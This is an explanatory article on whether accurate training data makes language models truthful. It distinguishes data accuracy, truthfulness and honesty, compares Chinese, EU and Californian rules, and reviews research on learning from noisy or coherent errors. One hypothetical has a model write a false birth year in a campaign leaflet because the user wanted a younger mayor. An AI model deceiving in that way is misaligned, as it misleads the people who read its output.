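# Does requiring accurate training data make AI models more truthful?

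## What is the difference between accurate data, a truthful model and an honest one?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on one. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, called the corpus. Several governments now tell developers that this training data must be true, accurate or free of errors, or that the finished model must be "truth-seeking". Accurate data, a truthful model and an honest model are separate things, and a developer can have one without the others. The rules, however, rest on the intuitive assumption that a model that learns from true statements will make true statements.

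### How developers build a language model

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The developer splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens in a text, averaged over the corpus. This objective doesn't measure whether the text is true, so where a page gives a wrong date, the model scores best on that page by predicting the wrong date.

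The amount of training data matters for any rule about it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in unusual detail how six models were made, four of which were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. According to the K2 team, a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so a rule meant to change that knowledge has to cover pretraining.

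Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text rather than one that answers questions. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or carries out a task, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning in five domains, one of which included abstention, meaning declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. Fine-tuning usually comes first, but developers may alternate the two. *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces two rounds of each in the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A model's statements therefore depend on the graders as well as the corpus.

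### What the corpus contains

Most of the text comes from the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl, a public web archive, by type of page. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of it, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections and forums 8.3%. Encyclopedia-style articles and academic writing, where a reader might expect checked facts, together made up 6.3%. Stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics made up another 1.9%.

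Developers usually add other collections. K2-Horizon's include Wikipedia, old books, court opinions, patents, European Parliament proceedings and medical papers. A mixture like this contains fiction, quotation, advertising and opinion, along with outdated prices and population figures and reports of what other people wrongly believe. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured storytelling in Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. They found that it varies within sources as well as between them, so a developer could not remove it by leaving out the books.

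Much of the newest training data is synthetic, which mostly means that other models wrote it. This includes about 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon tokens.

### Four terms and one mayor

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. Ilse Maren is the mayor of a town called Karsholm, and she was born on 14 March 1961.

Data accuracy is the share of factual statements in a training set that are true. If ten pages in the set give Maren's date of birth and all are correct except one that says 14 May, the data on that point is 90% accurate.

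A finished model is truthful to the extent that its factual statements match the world. A model that answers "14 March 1961" is truthful on this point, however it arrived at the answer. A model is honest to the extent that its statements match what it internally represents as true. A model that picked up 14 May from the faulty page and answers 14 May is honest but wrong. One that learned the right date but writes "born in 1971" in a campaign leaflet, because the user asked for a younger mayor, is dishonest.

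Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put this into logical form and added a further property, being undeluded. For any statement S, a truthful system states S only when S is true, an honest system states S only when it believes S, and an undeluded system believes S only when S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only truths. Accurate data bears most directly on what a system believes, and may not make it more honest. Evans and colleagues also point out that a system with no beliefs that never states anything satisfies all three definitions, so a useful standard has to require answers as well as the absence of falsehoods.

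"Belief" is a contested word for a program. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test that separates honesty from accuracy, defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Other researchers look for beliefs in the model's internal computations. Neither approach is sure to find one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true. Truthfulness is easier to test in this respect, because anyone with access to the birth register can check Maren's date without examining the model's internal computations.

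The last term is hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model produces with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Since the answers contradict one another, the model apparently held no stable belief about the date, so they would not count as lies under the definition in MASK.

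### From a rule to an answer

Suppose a government requires accurate training data, and a resident of Karsholm then asks a chatbot when the mayor was born. The rule relies on four steps to improve the answer:

1. Developers comply.
2. The statements in the corpus become true.
3. The model comes to represent the truth.
4. The model says what it represents.

Any one of these can fail while the rest of the machinery works.

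A developer fails to comply if it could correct the faulty page but doesn't, perhaps because nobody outside the company can inspect the corpus. Current practice is a long way from checking each fact. The K2 team ran automated classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents, but these score qualities such as educational value, and a well-written page with the wrong month in it could easily pass. The team decided not to verify most of the synthetic text. It argues that a worked solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that an error such as 2+2=5 amounts to one mislabelled token among correct ones. This is reasonable if the aim is a model that reasons well, but it also gives developers a technical reason, besides cost, to resist a strict rule.

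A developer may instead comply in good faith and make the corpus less accurate. Suppose the company takes the sensible step of checking every date of birth against a civic database, but the clerk who entered Maren's record typed a 5 instead of a 3 for the month. The check then changes the date on nine correct pages to 14 May, and the accuracy of the company's data on this point drops from 90% to zero.

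Even if all the training data is accurate, a mayor's birthday may appear on only one page. The model may learn that mayors have birthdays, and how people write them, without learning this mayor's. When a resident asks for it, the model then gives a plausible date, such as 2 August 1958. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that facts without repeated support in the training data lead to errors even when the data contains none.

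In the remaining case, the model has learned 14 March but outputs something else. Pressure in the prompt can cause this, as with the campaign leaflet, but it also happens without pressure. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the facts that models encode internally with the facts they express and found an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases a model's internal computations ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model did not produce it in any of 1,000 attempts. Although the resident still does not get the date, Ren and colleagues would not count this as lying, because their definition requires an intent to make someone believe the falsehood.

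A model can also answer correctly when some of its training data is wrong. If nine pages correctly give a date as March and one gives it as May, the model may well answer March. The number of errors in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the model's answers unless we know how the model handles those errors.

### Why "accurate" is hard to apply to a document

Accuracy has a settled meaning for databases. ISO (2008), the international standards body, publishes a data quality model, ISO/IEC 25012, for data "in a structured format", and confirmed it as current in 2025. *Accuracy*, a web page on the standard, defines data as accurate to the degree that it matches the "true value" of the attribute it is meant to record, judged for the use someone makes of it. The page also distinguishes syntactic from semantic accuracy. Roughly, recording Maren's date of birth as "14 Mrach" is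 a syntactic error, because no such month exists, and recording it as "14 May" is a semantic one, because the date exists but is not hers. The definition works here because a field labelled "date of birth" has one intended attribute and one true value. A web page has no such labels, and many of its sentences do not assert anything about the world in the author's own voice.

A sentence can accurately report a false belief. If a survey found that one resident in three thinks the mayor was born abroad, a sentence saying so is accurate even though the belief is false. An automated check that picks out the inner claim would delete the sentence, along with much history, opinion research and fact-checking. This is a practical risk if developers use models as the checkers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines a closely related confusion, in which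 a model asked whether a user believes a claim fact-checks the claim instead. Keeping such text is also risky. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training on documents clearly marked as false still shifted what models believed, so a document can be accurate as a whole and still teach a falsehood.

Novels raise a different difficulty, because it is unclear how to count their statements in a percentage of true ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes statements about fictional places as neither true nor false, since the places do not exist. A regulator could treat fiction as error and have it removed, but models would lose some ability as a result. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an early language model, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on fiction as well. The Wikipedia-only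 version predicted Wikipedia text better overall, but the version with fiction did better on words such as "you" and "could". Well-known fiction also does not seem to mislead models much about what exists. In a test in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model gave real things an average probability of 0.994 of being real, and things from known fiction 0.002.

"Karsholm has 48,200 inhabitants" was true when the town published it in 2019 but is false now. A rule that judged each statement as of the day it was written would pass outdated pages, while one that judged it as of the day of training would fail most newspaper archives. Dates would help on the pages that have them. But old text also affects which year a model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined which verb tenses models pair with which years,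 and found that in two versions of the open model OLMo 2 the pairings closely follow those in the pretraining text. A page from 2019 therefore contributes both an old population figure and a little evidence that the year is 2019.

A legislator who requires training data to be "accurate" must either decide such cases or leave them to developers, and the choice affects what the corpus contains. The question is whether the requirement makes the answers of models trained on that corpus more truthful.

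## What do the laws require of training data?

Neither China nor the European Union requires a chatbot's training data to be true, though both first proposed stricter rules than they adopted. A Chinese draft of April 2023 would have required companies to ensure that their training data was true. The European Commission's 2021 proposal called for data "free of errors", but only for certain high-risk systems. The final texts only require companies to work towards accuracy.

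Lawyers call this the difference between a duty of result and a duty of effort. A courier who promises delivery by noon has a duty of result, and breaches it if the parcel arrives at one. A doctor normally has a duty of effort. She must treat the patient competently, but she doesn't breach her duty just because the patient stays ill. Suppose one page in a corpus gives the birthday of Karsholm's mayor as 14 May instead of 14 March. That page alone would breach a duty of result. To establish a breach of a duty of effort, a regulator would have to show that the developer's checks were inadequate, and one wrong month among billions of pages is very little evidence of that.

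### How China's rule changed in three months

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Article 7 of DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), requires providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their pretraining and fine-tuning data. Article 4 adds that generated content "shall be true and accurate". If a user reported output that broke the rules, the provider would have had three months to stop the model from producing it again, through further training or similar methods. A provider that refused to make corrections, or whose violation was serious, would have faced suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000.

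The draft thus required companies to ensure that both their training data and their models' output were accurate. A company could have met the first duty and still broken the second, because a model trained on accurate data can give inaccurate answers.

The final version, called the Interim Measures, appeared in July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. Article 7 now requires providers to "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data", and to increase its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, according to the translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Article 4 similarly requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. The final version dropped the three-month deadline and the fines. Authorities can still issue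 warnings, criticize companies publicly and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if a company refuses or the case is serious. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023), a law firm commentary, notes that authorities can also impose financial penalties under other legislation.

Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the regulator's retreat from the draft as a move from obligations about outcomes to obligations about conduct. They think comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime probably influenced the revision. They also read it as an admission that developers rely so heavily on text from the internet that guaranteeing the data is true is practically impossible. The regulator also wanted to promote development, so the final text gives development and security equal weight and adds provisions to encourage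 innovation.

The new wording of Article 7 gives neither a starting point nor a target for the "increase" in accuracy, so raising the accuracy of a corpus from 80% to 81% would count as an increase. The word "effective" makes the requirement somewhat stricter, since a measure that leaves the data no better is hard to call effective. But a regulator could enforce that only if someone measured the accuracy of the data before and after. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, observe that many provisions lack operational detail, and that the meaning of accurate and reliable output in particular depends on later rules and standards.

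The Interim Measures are also narrower than the draft, which covered research and development. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a bank that trains a model for its own staff, or a university that never releases one, has no duty under Article 7.

### What the Chinese standards test

The technical details come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, whose drafting groups include companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as state laboratories and universities. Its first detailed document on the subject, TC260-003, is available in English as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It sets out a sequence of checks on a corpus:

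1. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the provider assesses a sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, the provider checks again and applies the same 5% limit before training.
3. The provider filters the whole corpus with keywords, automated classifiers and manual inspection.
4. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the corpus, and at least 96% must pass.
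5. Software examines at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two apply only to services with higher safety requirements, for instance in medicine or psychological counselling.

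Only two of the 31 directly mention false or inaccurate content. One is spreading "false and harmful information", which doesn't cover harmless mistakes. The other is content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", which is one of the two that apply only to sensitive services. A page that gives the wrong birthday for the mayor of Karsholm therefore passes, while an accurate page can fail, for example because it reveals a trade secret or someone's private information.

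The tools for the automated check reflect the same priorities. A provider needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering the 17 risks that concern core values and discrimination, with at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk. Keywords can identify an insult or a banned slogan, but they can't show that a date such as "14 May" is wrong.

The sample sizes are statistically reasonable. If 96% of a corpus is acceptable, a random sample of 4,000 items will usually give a figure within about 0.6 percentage points of that, however large the corpus is. The other 4% can still be a lot of text, and would be 310 million of the 7.75 billion web documents that the K2-Horizon team processed. A regulator could estimate data accuracy the same way, by drawing 4,000 factual statements and having people check them. This would take longer, because an inspector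 can recognise pornography at a glance but has to look up a birthday. The sampling would work, but the regulator would have to pay for the checks and define accuracy.

Two national standards followed, both issued in April 2025 and in effect since 1 November of that year. One, GB/T 45654, builds on TC260-003 and covers the whole service. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the limits of 5%, 96% and 98%. To assess the safety of outputs, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks. The model must also decline at least 95% of the questions it ought to decline, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. For accuracy, the provider must use technical measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception. The assessor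 reviews documents to confirm that such measures exist, but the standard requires no factual test or minimum accuracy score.

Only the labels and sample answers that people write for training are checked directly for accuracy. GB/T 45654 requires someone to inspect a sample from each batch of ordinary annotations, but it doesn't set a sample size. If the content is inaccurate, the provider has the batch annotated again, while illegal content invalidates the batch.

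The other standard, GB/T 45652, covers only training data and comes closest to the original idea of 2023. The Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires providers to assess the *zhenshixing* of both pretraining and fine-tuning data. An assessor checks design documents, logs and equipment to see whether the provider did so. The standard prescribes no method, sample or pass rate for the assessment. On a literal reading, a company could find that a third of its corpus was false, record the finding and meet the requirement.

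Even the meaning of the key word is uncertain. The same word is the first of the four qualities in Article 7, where the Library of Congress (2023) translates it as "veracity", AGORA's copy has "truth", and Slaughter and May uses "authenticity". Authenticity is different from truth, since a genuine newspaper page from 1987 is authentic even if its reporter got the story wrong. In a standard about data security, an assessor might reasonably look for forged or tampered files instead of false statements. Diversity, the last of the four qualities, has numerical thresholds. Each type of data must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1%.

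GB/T 45652 goes further on fine-tuning data, which providers must check for incorrect knowledge. In specialised fields, they must also find and deal with misstatements, misleading content and fabrications. If they train on text written by another AI system, they need a procedure for assessing the risk of hallucination. The assessor samples at least 10% of the collection records (or, in specialised fields, 1,000 records) and confirms that each contains the provider's conclusion on these points, but does not check the facts. The emphasis on fine-tuning is also poorly suited to the purpose of Article 7, because a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, as the K2 team reported.

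GB/T denotes a recommended standard, but the rules have more force in practice. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, and TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 both support that process. Under TC260-003, the provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it does its own assessment, senior managers, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated GB/T 45654, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

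### The European Union and the word "possible"

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates data quality. In the Commission's proposal of April 2021, paragraph 3 of that article required training, validation and testing data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. (Developers use validation data to tune a system and testing data to evaluate it.) Read literally, this required developers to achieve that standard, not just to work towards it, and no large data set could meet it.

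The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, introduced this change early. On 13 January 2022, its French presidency circulated a compromise text that inserted the words "to the best extent possible". According to an explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the words were added because data sets "can never be completely free of errors".

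The European Parliament voted on its own amendments 17 months later, in June 2023. It wanted data sets to be "appropriately vetted for errors", which requires a check but doesn't specify how accurate the data must be afterwards. Parliament similarly softened neighbouring provisions. The Commission's version of Article 15 required high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults in operation. Parliament's version, printed beside it on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, called for measures to make them "as resilient as possible".

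The final Act kept the Council's phrase and added two qualifications that were not in the presidency's text of January 2022. Data must now be "sufficiently" representative, and its quality depends on the system's "intended purpose". For a system that assesses loan applications, a misspelt street name in the training records probably doesn't matter, while a wrong income does. The Act requires only effort, but on paper it requires more than China's rules do. A company that has improved its data somewhat may have taken effective measures, as China requires, but it has not done the best possible, as the Act requires, if it leaves in an error that it knows of and could easily correct.

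Summaries of the rule often omit the qualification. On the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a short summary at the top calls for data sets that are "free of errors", although the binding text below it includes the full phrase. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, in *How Data-Related AI Research can Support Technical Solutions for Regulatory Compliance*, likewise shorten the criteria to "relevant, representative, error-free". Someone who read only these summaries would think Article 10 requires the data to actually be error-free.

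Article 10 is also narrow in scope. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess credit. Data for these systems often resembles a database, where an error is fairly easy to define. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it answers questions about mayors. If a company builds a recruitment tool on top of a language model, the tool falls under Article 10, but the article doesn't specify how its criteria apply to the trillions of tokens on which another company trained the underlying model.

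These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendments changed other parts of Article 10 but left the sentence on errors as it was.

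For general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, the Act instead requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under this rule, the content can be full of errors as long as the summary describes it properly. Mayor Maren's birthday is also personal data, so the accuracy principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can apply to it separately.

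Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy for their intended purpose, and the provider has to declare that level in the instructions for use. For a tool that screens job applications, accuracy presumably means how often it classifies them correctly. The declared level gives buyers a figure to compare, which neither Article 10 nor the Chinese standards provide, but it does not measure a chatbot's truthfulness.

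### Disclosure in California

In the United States, federal orders call for "truth-seeking" AI, while California has a law on training data. AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they trained on, but does not require that data to be accurate. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the law's twelve categories of information, which include the types of data, how the developer obtained and cleaned it, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or synthetic material.

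Under disclosure laws, a developer must produce a document describing its training data. A developer that trained only on conspiracy forums could comply by truthfully saying so. The theory behind such laws is that other people will act on the information: copyright holders can look for their work, researchers can examine the sources, and customers can choose a different product.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, went to court against AB 2013. It argued that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. If even a general summary can lead to a constitutional case, a rule that let inspectors check individual statements in a corpus would probably meet more resistance, since they would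 need to see the corpus itself.

Orr complains that the disclosures reveal too little. OpenAI's, for instance, lists public internet sources, licensed data sets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. That list would describe most large developers' data, and it doesn't indicate how many of the statements in the data are true. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to stay vague.

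Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would help much, because a list of contents does not show why a developer chose them. Research suggests that the order in which web crawlers fetch pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Developers then make further choices as they filter and label the data, and afterwards they document the process as tidier than it was. Orr is concerned with accountability in general, but his argument applies with some force to accuracy. To judge whether a company's measures were effective, or the best possible, a regulator needs to know which errors the company looked for and what it did when it found them, and an inventory of sources does not include that information.

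### Has any of this made models more truthful?

Neither the official texts described here nor Zou and Zhang, Sun and Zeng, or Orr report evidence that a rule changed how truthful models are. A regulator could test this by asking models the same factual questions before and after a rule takes effect, but the rules do not provide for such a test. It is too early for evidence on the EU's Article 10, and California's law does not aim at accuracy.

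China's rule has applied since August 2023, long enough to study its effect. Comparing models from before and after that date would be misleading, because models everywhere have improved since then for other reasons. The exemption for non-public models might allow a better comparison. If a company trains one model for the public and a similar one for internal use, Article 7 covers only the first, and a difference in factual accuracy between them would be at least weak evidence that the rule has an effect. However, the company may well use the same training data for both.

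The table compares the rules as they bear on accuracy.

| Rule | What it governs | Duty | Who is covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, draft Measures (April 2023, never in force) | Data and output | Result: both must be true and accurate | Developers and providers of generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
| China, Interim Measures (since August 2023) | Data and output | Effort: "effective measures" | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Government departments, through inspections and, for some services, security assessments |
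| China, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 | Data, process and output | Result for prohibited content, mainly effort for accuracy | Providers of such services | The provider or an outside assessor; authorities use the results in registration |
| China, GB/T 45652 | Data and process | Result for prohibited content; for truth, a duty to carry out an assessment | Providers of such services | The provider or an outside assessor |
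| EU AI Act, Article 10(3) (from December 2027) | Data | Effort: "to the best extent possible" | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider, official assessment bodies and national authorities |
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Disclosure about data | Result: publish the summary | Developers of general-purpose models | European Commission |
| California, AB 2013 (since January 2026) | Disclosure about data and process | Result: publish the summary | Developers of generative AI | Anyone who reads the summary; no check on accuracy of the data |

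## Can a model learn the right answer from data full of mistakes?

A model can learn the right answer from data in which most answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers don't agree with one another. If they do agree, far fewer are enough to mislead it. Two datasets with the same share of true statements can therefore produce models that differ greatly in truthfulness, which is a problem for a rule that only requires developers to raise that share.

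Researchers first studied this question with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. An experimenter can mislabel any number of the training pictures, in any pattern, then test the network on new pictures with correct labels.

### Eleven labels against ten

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Several of their networks learned every random label, but they classified only about 10% of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing. Another network learned 95.2% of a million random labels in a larger collection with 1,000 classes. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the random share rose.

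In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found that networks can learn from very noisy data, even though they have room to memorise every mistake in it. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for every correctly labelled picture they added up to 100 with random labels. At the highest noise level, their best network still identified 91% of new digits.

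A model can learn the right answer from mostly wrong labels if the right answer is still the most common one. Suppose a picture of a 3 has one correct label and 100 labels chosen at random from the ten digits. About ten of the random labels will be "3", so the right answer has about 11 labels and each of the nine wrong answers has about ten. "3" is the most common label even though about 89% of the labels are wrong.

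In a single set of 101 labels, the correct digit has an expected lead of only one label, but the gap between two digits typically varies by four or five, so some wrong digit usually comes out ahead. Combining the labels from many pictures of 3s solves the problem, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of sets while the random variation grows only with its square root. Over 1,000 sets, the expected lead is 1,000 labels and the typical variation is about 140. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that something similar happens during training. A network learns from a batch of examples at a time, and within a batch the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up.

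The network needs more correct examples when the labels are noisier. With ten random labels per correct one, it needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy; with 50, it needed about 10,000. For a given amount of data, clean labels always did better than noisy ones. The number of correct examples also partly explains why the results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, who replaced correct labels with random ones, while Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added noisy ones. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, losing correct examples did more damage than gaining wrong ones. Deleting doubtful pages could therefore harm a model if it also removes many true statements.

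*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later proved a limit for this tolerance. If there are K classes and the errors are spread evenly across them, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, where the right label is only as common as each wrong one.

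### When the mistakes agree

A lead of 11 to 10 is easy to overturn. If two of the wrong labels on our picture change from other digits to "8", there are twelve 8s and eleven 3s. The share of wrong labels hasn't changed, but the most common label is now wrong.

Rolnick and colleagues tested uneven errors by adding 20 noisy labels for each correct one and skewing them towards particular digits. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one, then dropped. They also assumed nobody was choosing the errors to cause harm, which is reasonable for careless labelling but less so for data from the web.

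The same arithmetic applies to the mayor of Karsholm. Suppose 100 web pages give her date of birth and only 20 have the correct date, 14 March. If the errors on the other 80 are independent, no wrong date is likely to appear more than a few times, and 14 March is easily the most common. If 30 of the 80 instead repeat 14 May from the same newspaper, 14 May is the most common, although the data is still 20% accurate.

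A language model's answer also depends on its temperature, a setting the developer uses to control how it chooses among possible tokens. At temperature 1, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so if it has learned that 14 March has a probability of 20%, it gives that date one time in five. Near temperature 0, it nearly always picks the most probable token. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that in a simple setting a model that imitates several sources can't beat the best of them at temperature 1, but may do so at a low temperature, which amounts to taking a majority vote among them. In their chess experiments, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less diversity in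 its data.

Some of the same researchers then studied facts instead of chess. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of people and places and simulated 100 sources that wrote about it. Each source was right about only 20% of the facts and made its errors independently of the others. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on what these sources wrote. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed near the sources' 20% at temperature 1.

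Abreu and colleagues warn that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a majority vote won't always give the right answer. A model can still do well if people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. In another experiment, each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, and with enough such sources the model again became highly accurate. Lawyers write more about law than dentists do, but it is less certain that experts outnumber everyone else on a popular topic such as diet.

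### One right answer and one wrong one

If right and wrong answers are equally common in the training data, any preference a model shows for the right ones must come from something other than frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built corpora with this balance. Each contains 5,000 math problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and every problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

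In one corpus the errors are random. One wrong solution might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11, and the next might contain an unrelated mistake. In the other corpus the errors are coherent, meaning that all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule. For instance, they might always expand a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac. Half of the solutions in each corpus are correct, so the two are equally accurate.

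The scoring needs some care. Earlier experiments usually compared the probability of the right answer with that of a single wrong one. Suppose a model gives 50% to the right answer and spreads the other 50% over ten possible errors. The right answer then beats any one error by 50 to 5, but only because the errors split the vote, and the model as a whole doesn't lean towards the truth. Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, about 12 on average, and adds up their probabilities:

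share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

A model that merely copies the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take.

A model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer a 59.0% share of the probability against random errors, and 59.4% on a second corpus with a different error generator. The older method, which scores the right answer against only the error in the corpus, would have given the same model 77.6%, making its advantage over 50% look three times as large. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters scored below 50% on the main corpus, partly because they assigned probability to wrong strings that never appeared in training.

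Correct solutions had no advantage over coherent errors at any of these sizes, with a share of 43.5% to 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts get more probability, so these figures don't show that the models favoured the false rule. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

The difference also affects the answers that models write. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve new problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with coherent errors got 35.5% right. This shows that data accuracy alone doesn't determine truthfulness, although part of the gap arises because the models pick their most probable answer, and the right answer is more likely to rank first when the errors are scattered across many wrong answers.

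The effect of larger amounts of noise also depended on whether the errors were random or coherent. With four random errors for each correct solution, the right answer still had a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% that copying the frequencies in the data would give. With coherent errors, a small model followed the majority. It gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

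### Errors that a model can predict

Most real falsehoods fall somewhere between pure accidents and the product of one rule. Krestnikov tested such a case with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The corpus contained many different wrong answers, but a visible feature of each problem determined which one appeared. For example, a wrong solution might add 4 to the correct product if a certain number in the problem ends in 3, and add 9 if it ends in 7. A model can learn which error goes with which feature. In a comparison corpus, a more complicated formula determined the error, and the models failed to learn it.

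| How the corpus produces its wrong answers | Parameters | Share for the right answer (copying gives about 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| A random error in each problem | 86 million | 59.0% |
| One false rule per type of problem | 3.5 to 86 million | 43.5% to 48.8% |
| A random error in each problem | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 49.3% to 50.7% |
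| An error chosen by one visible digit | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| An error chosen by a formula the models did not learn | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 53.2% to 56.1% |

The right answer thus lost its advantage once the models could predict the errors, but that doesn't mean they came to favour the false answers. When compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selects, the right answer still had a share of about 65% in the 474-million-parameter model. The low overall share may mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer, but Krestnikov did not keep the data needed to confirm this. The corpora also contained different problems, so some may have been harder to learn.

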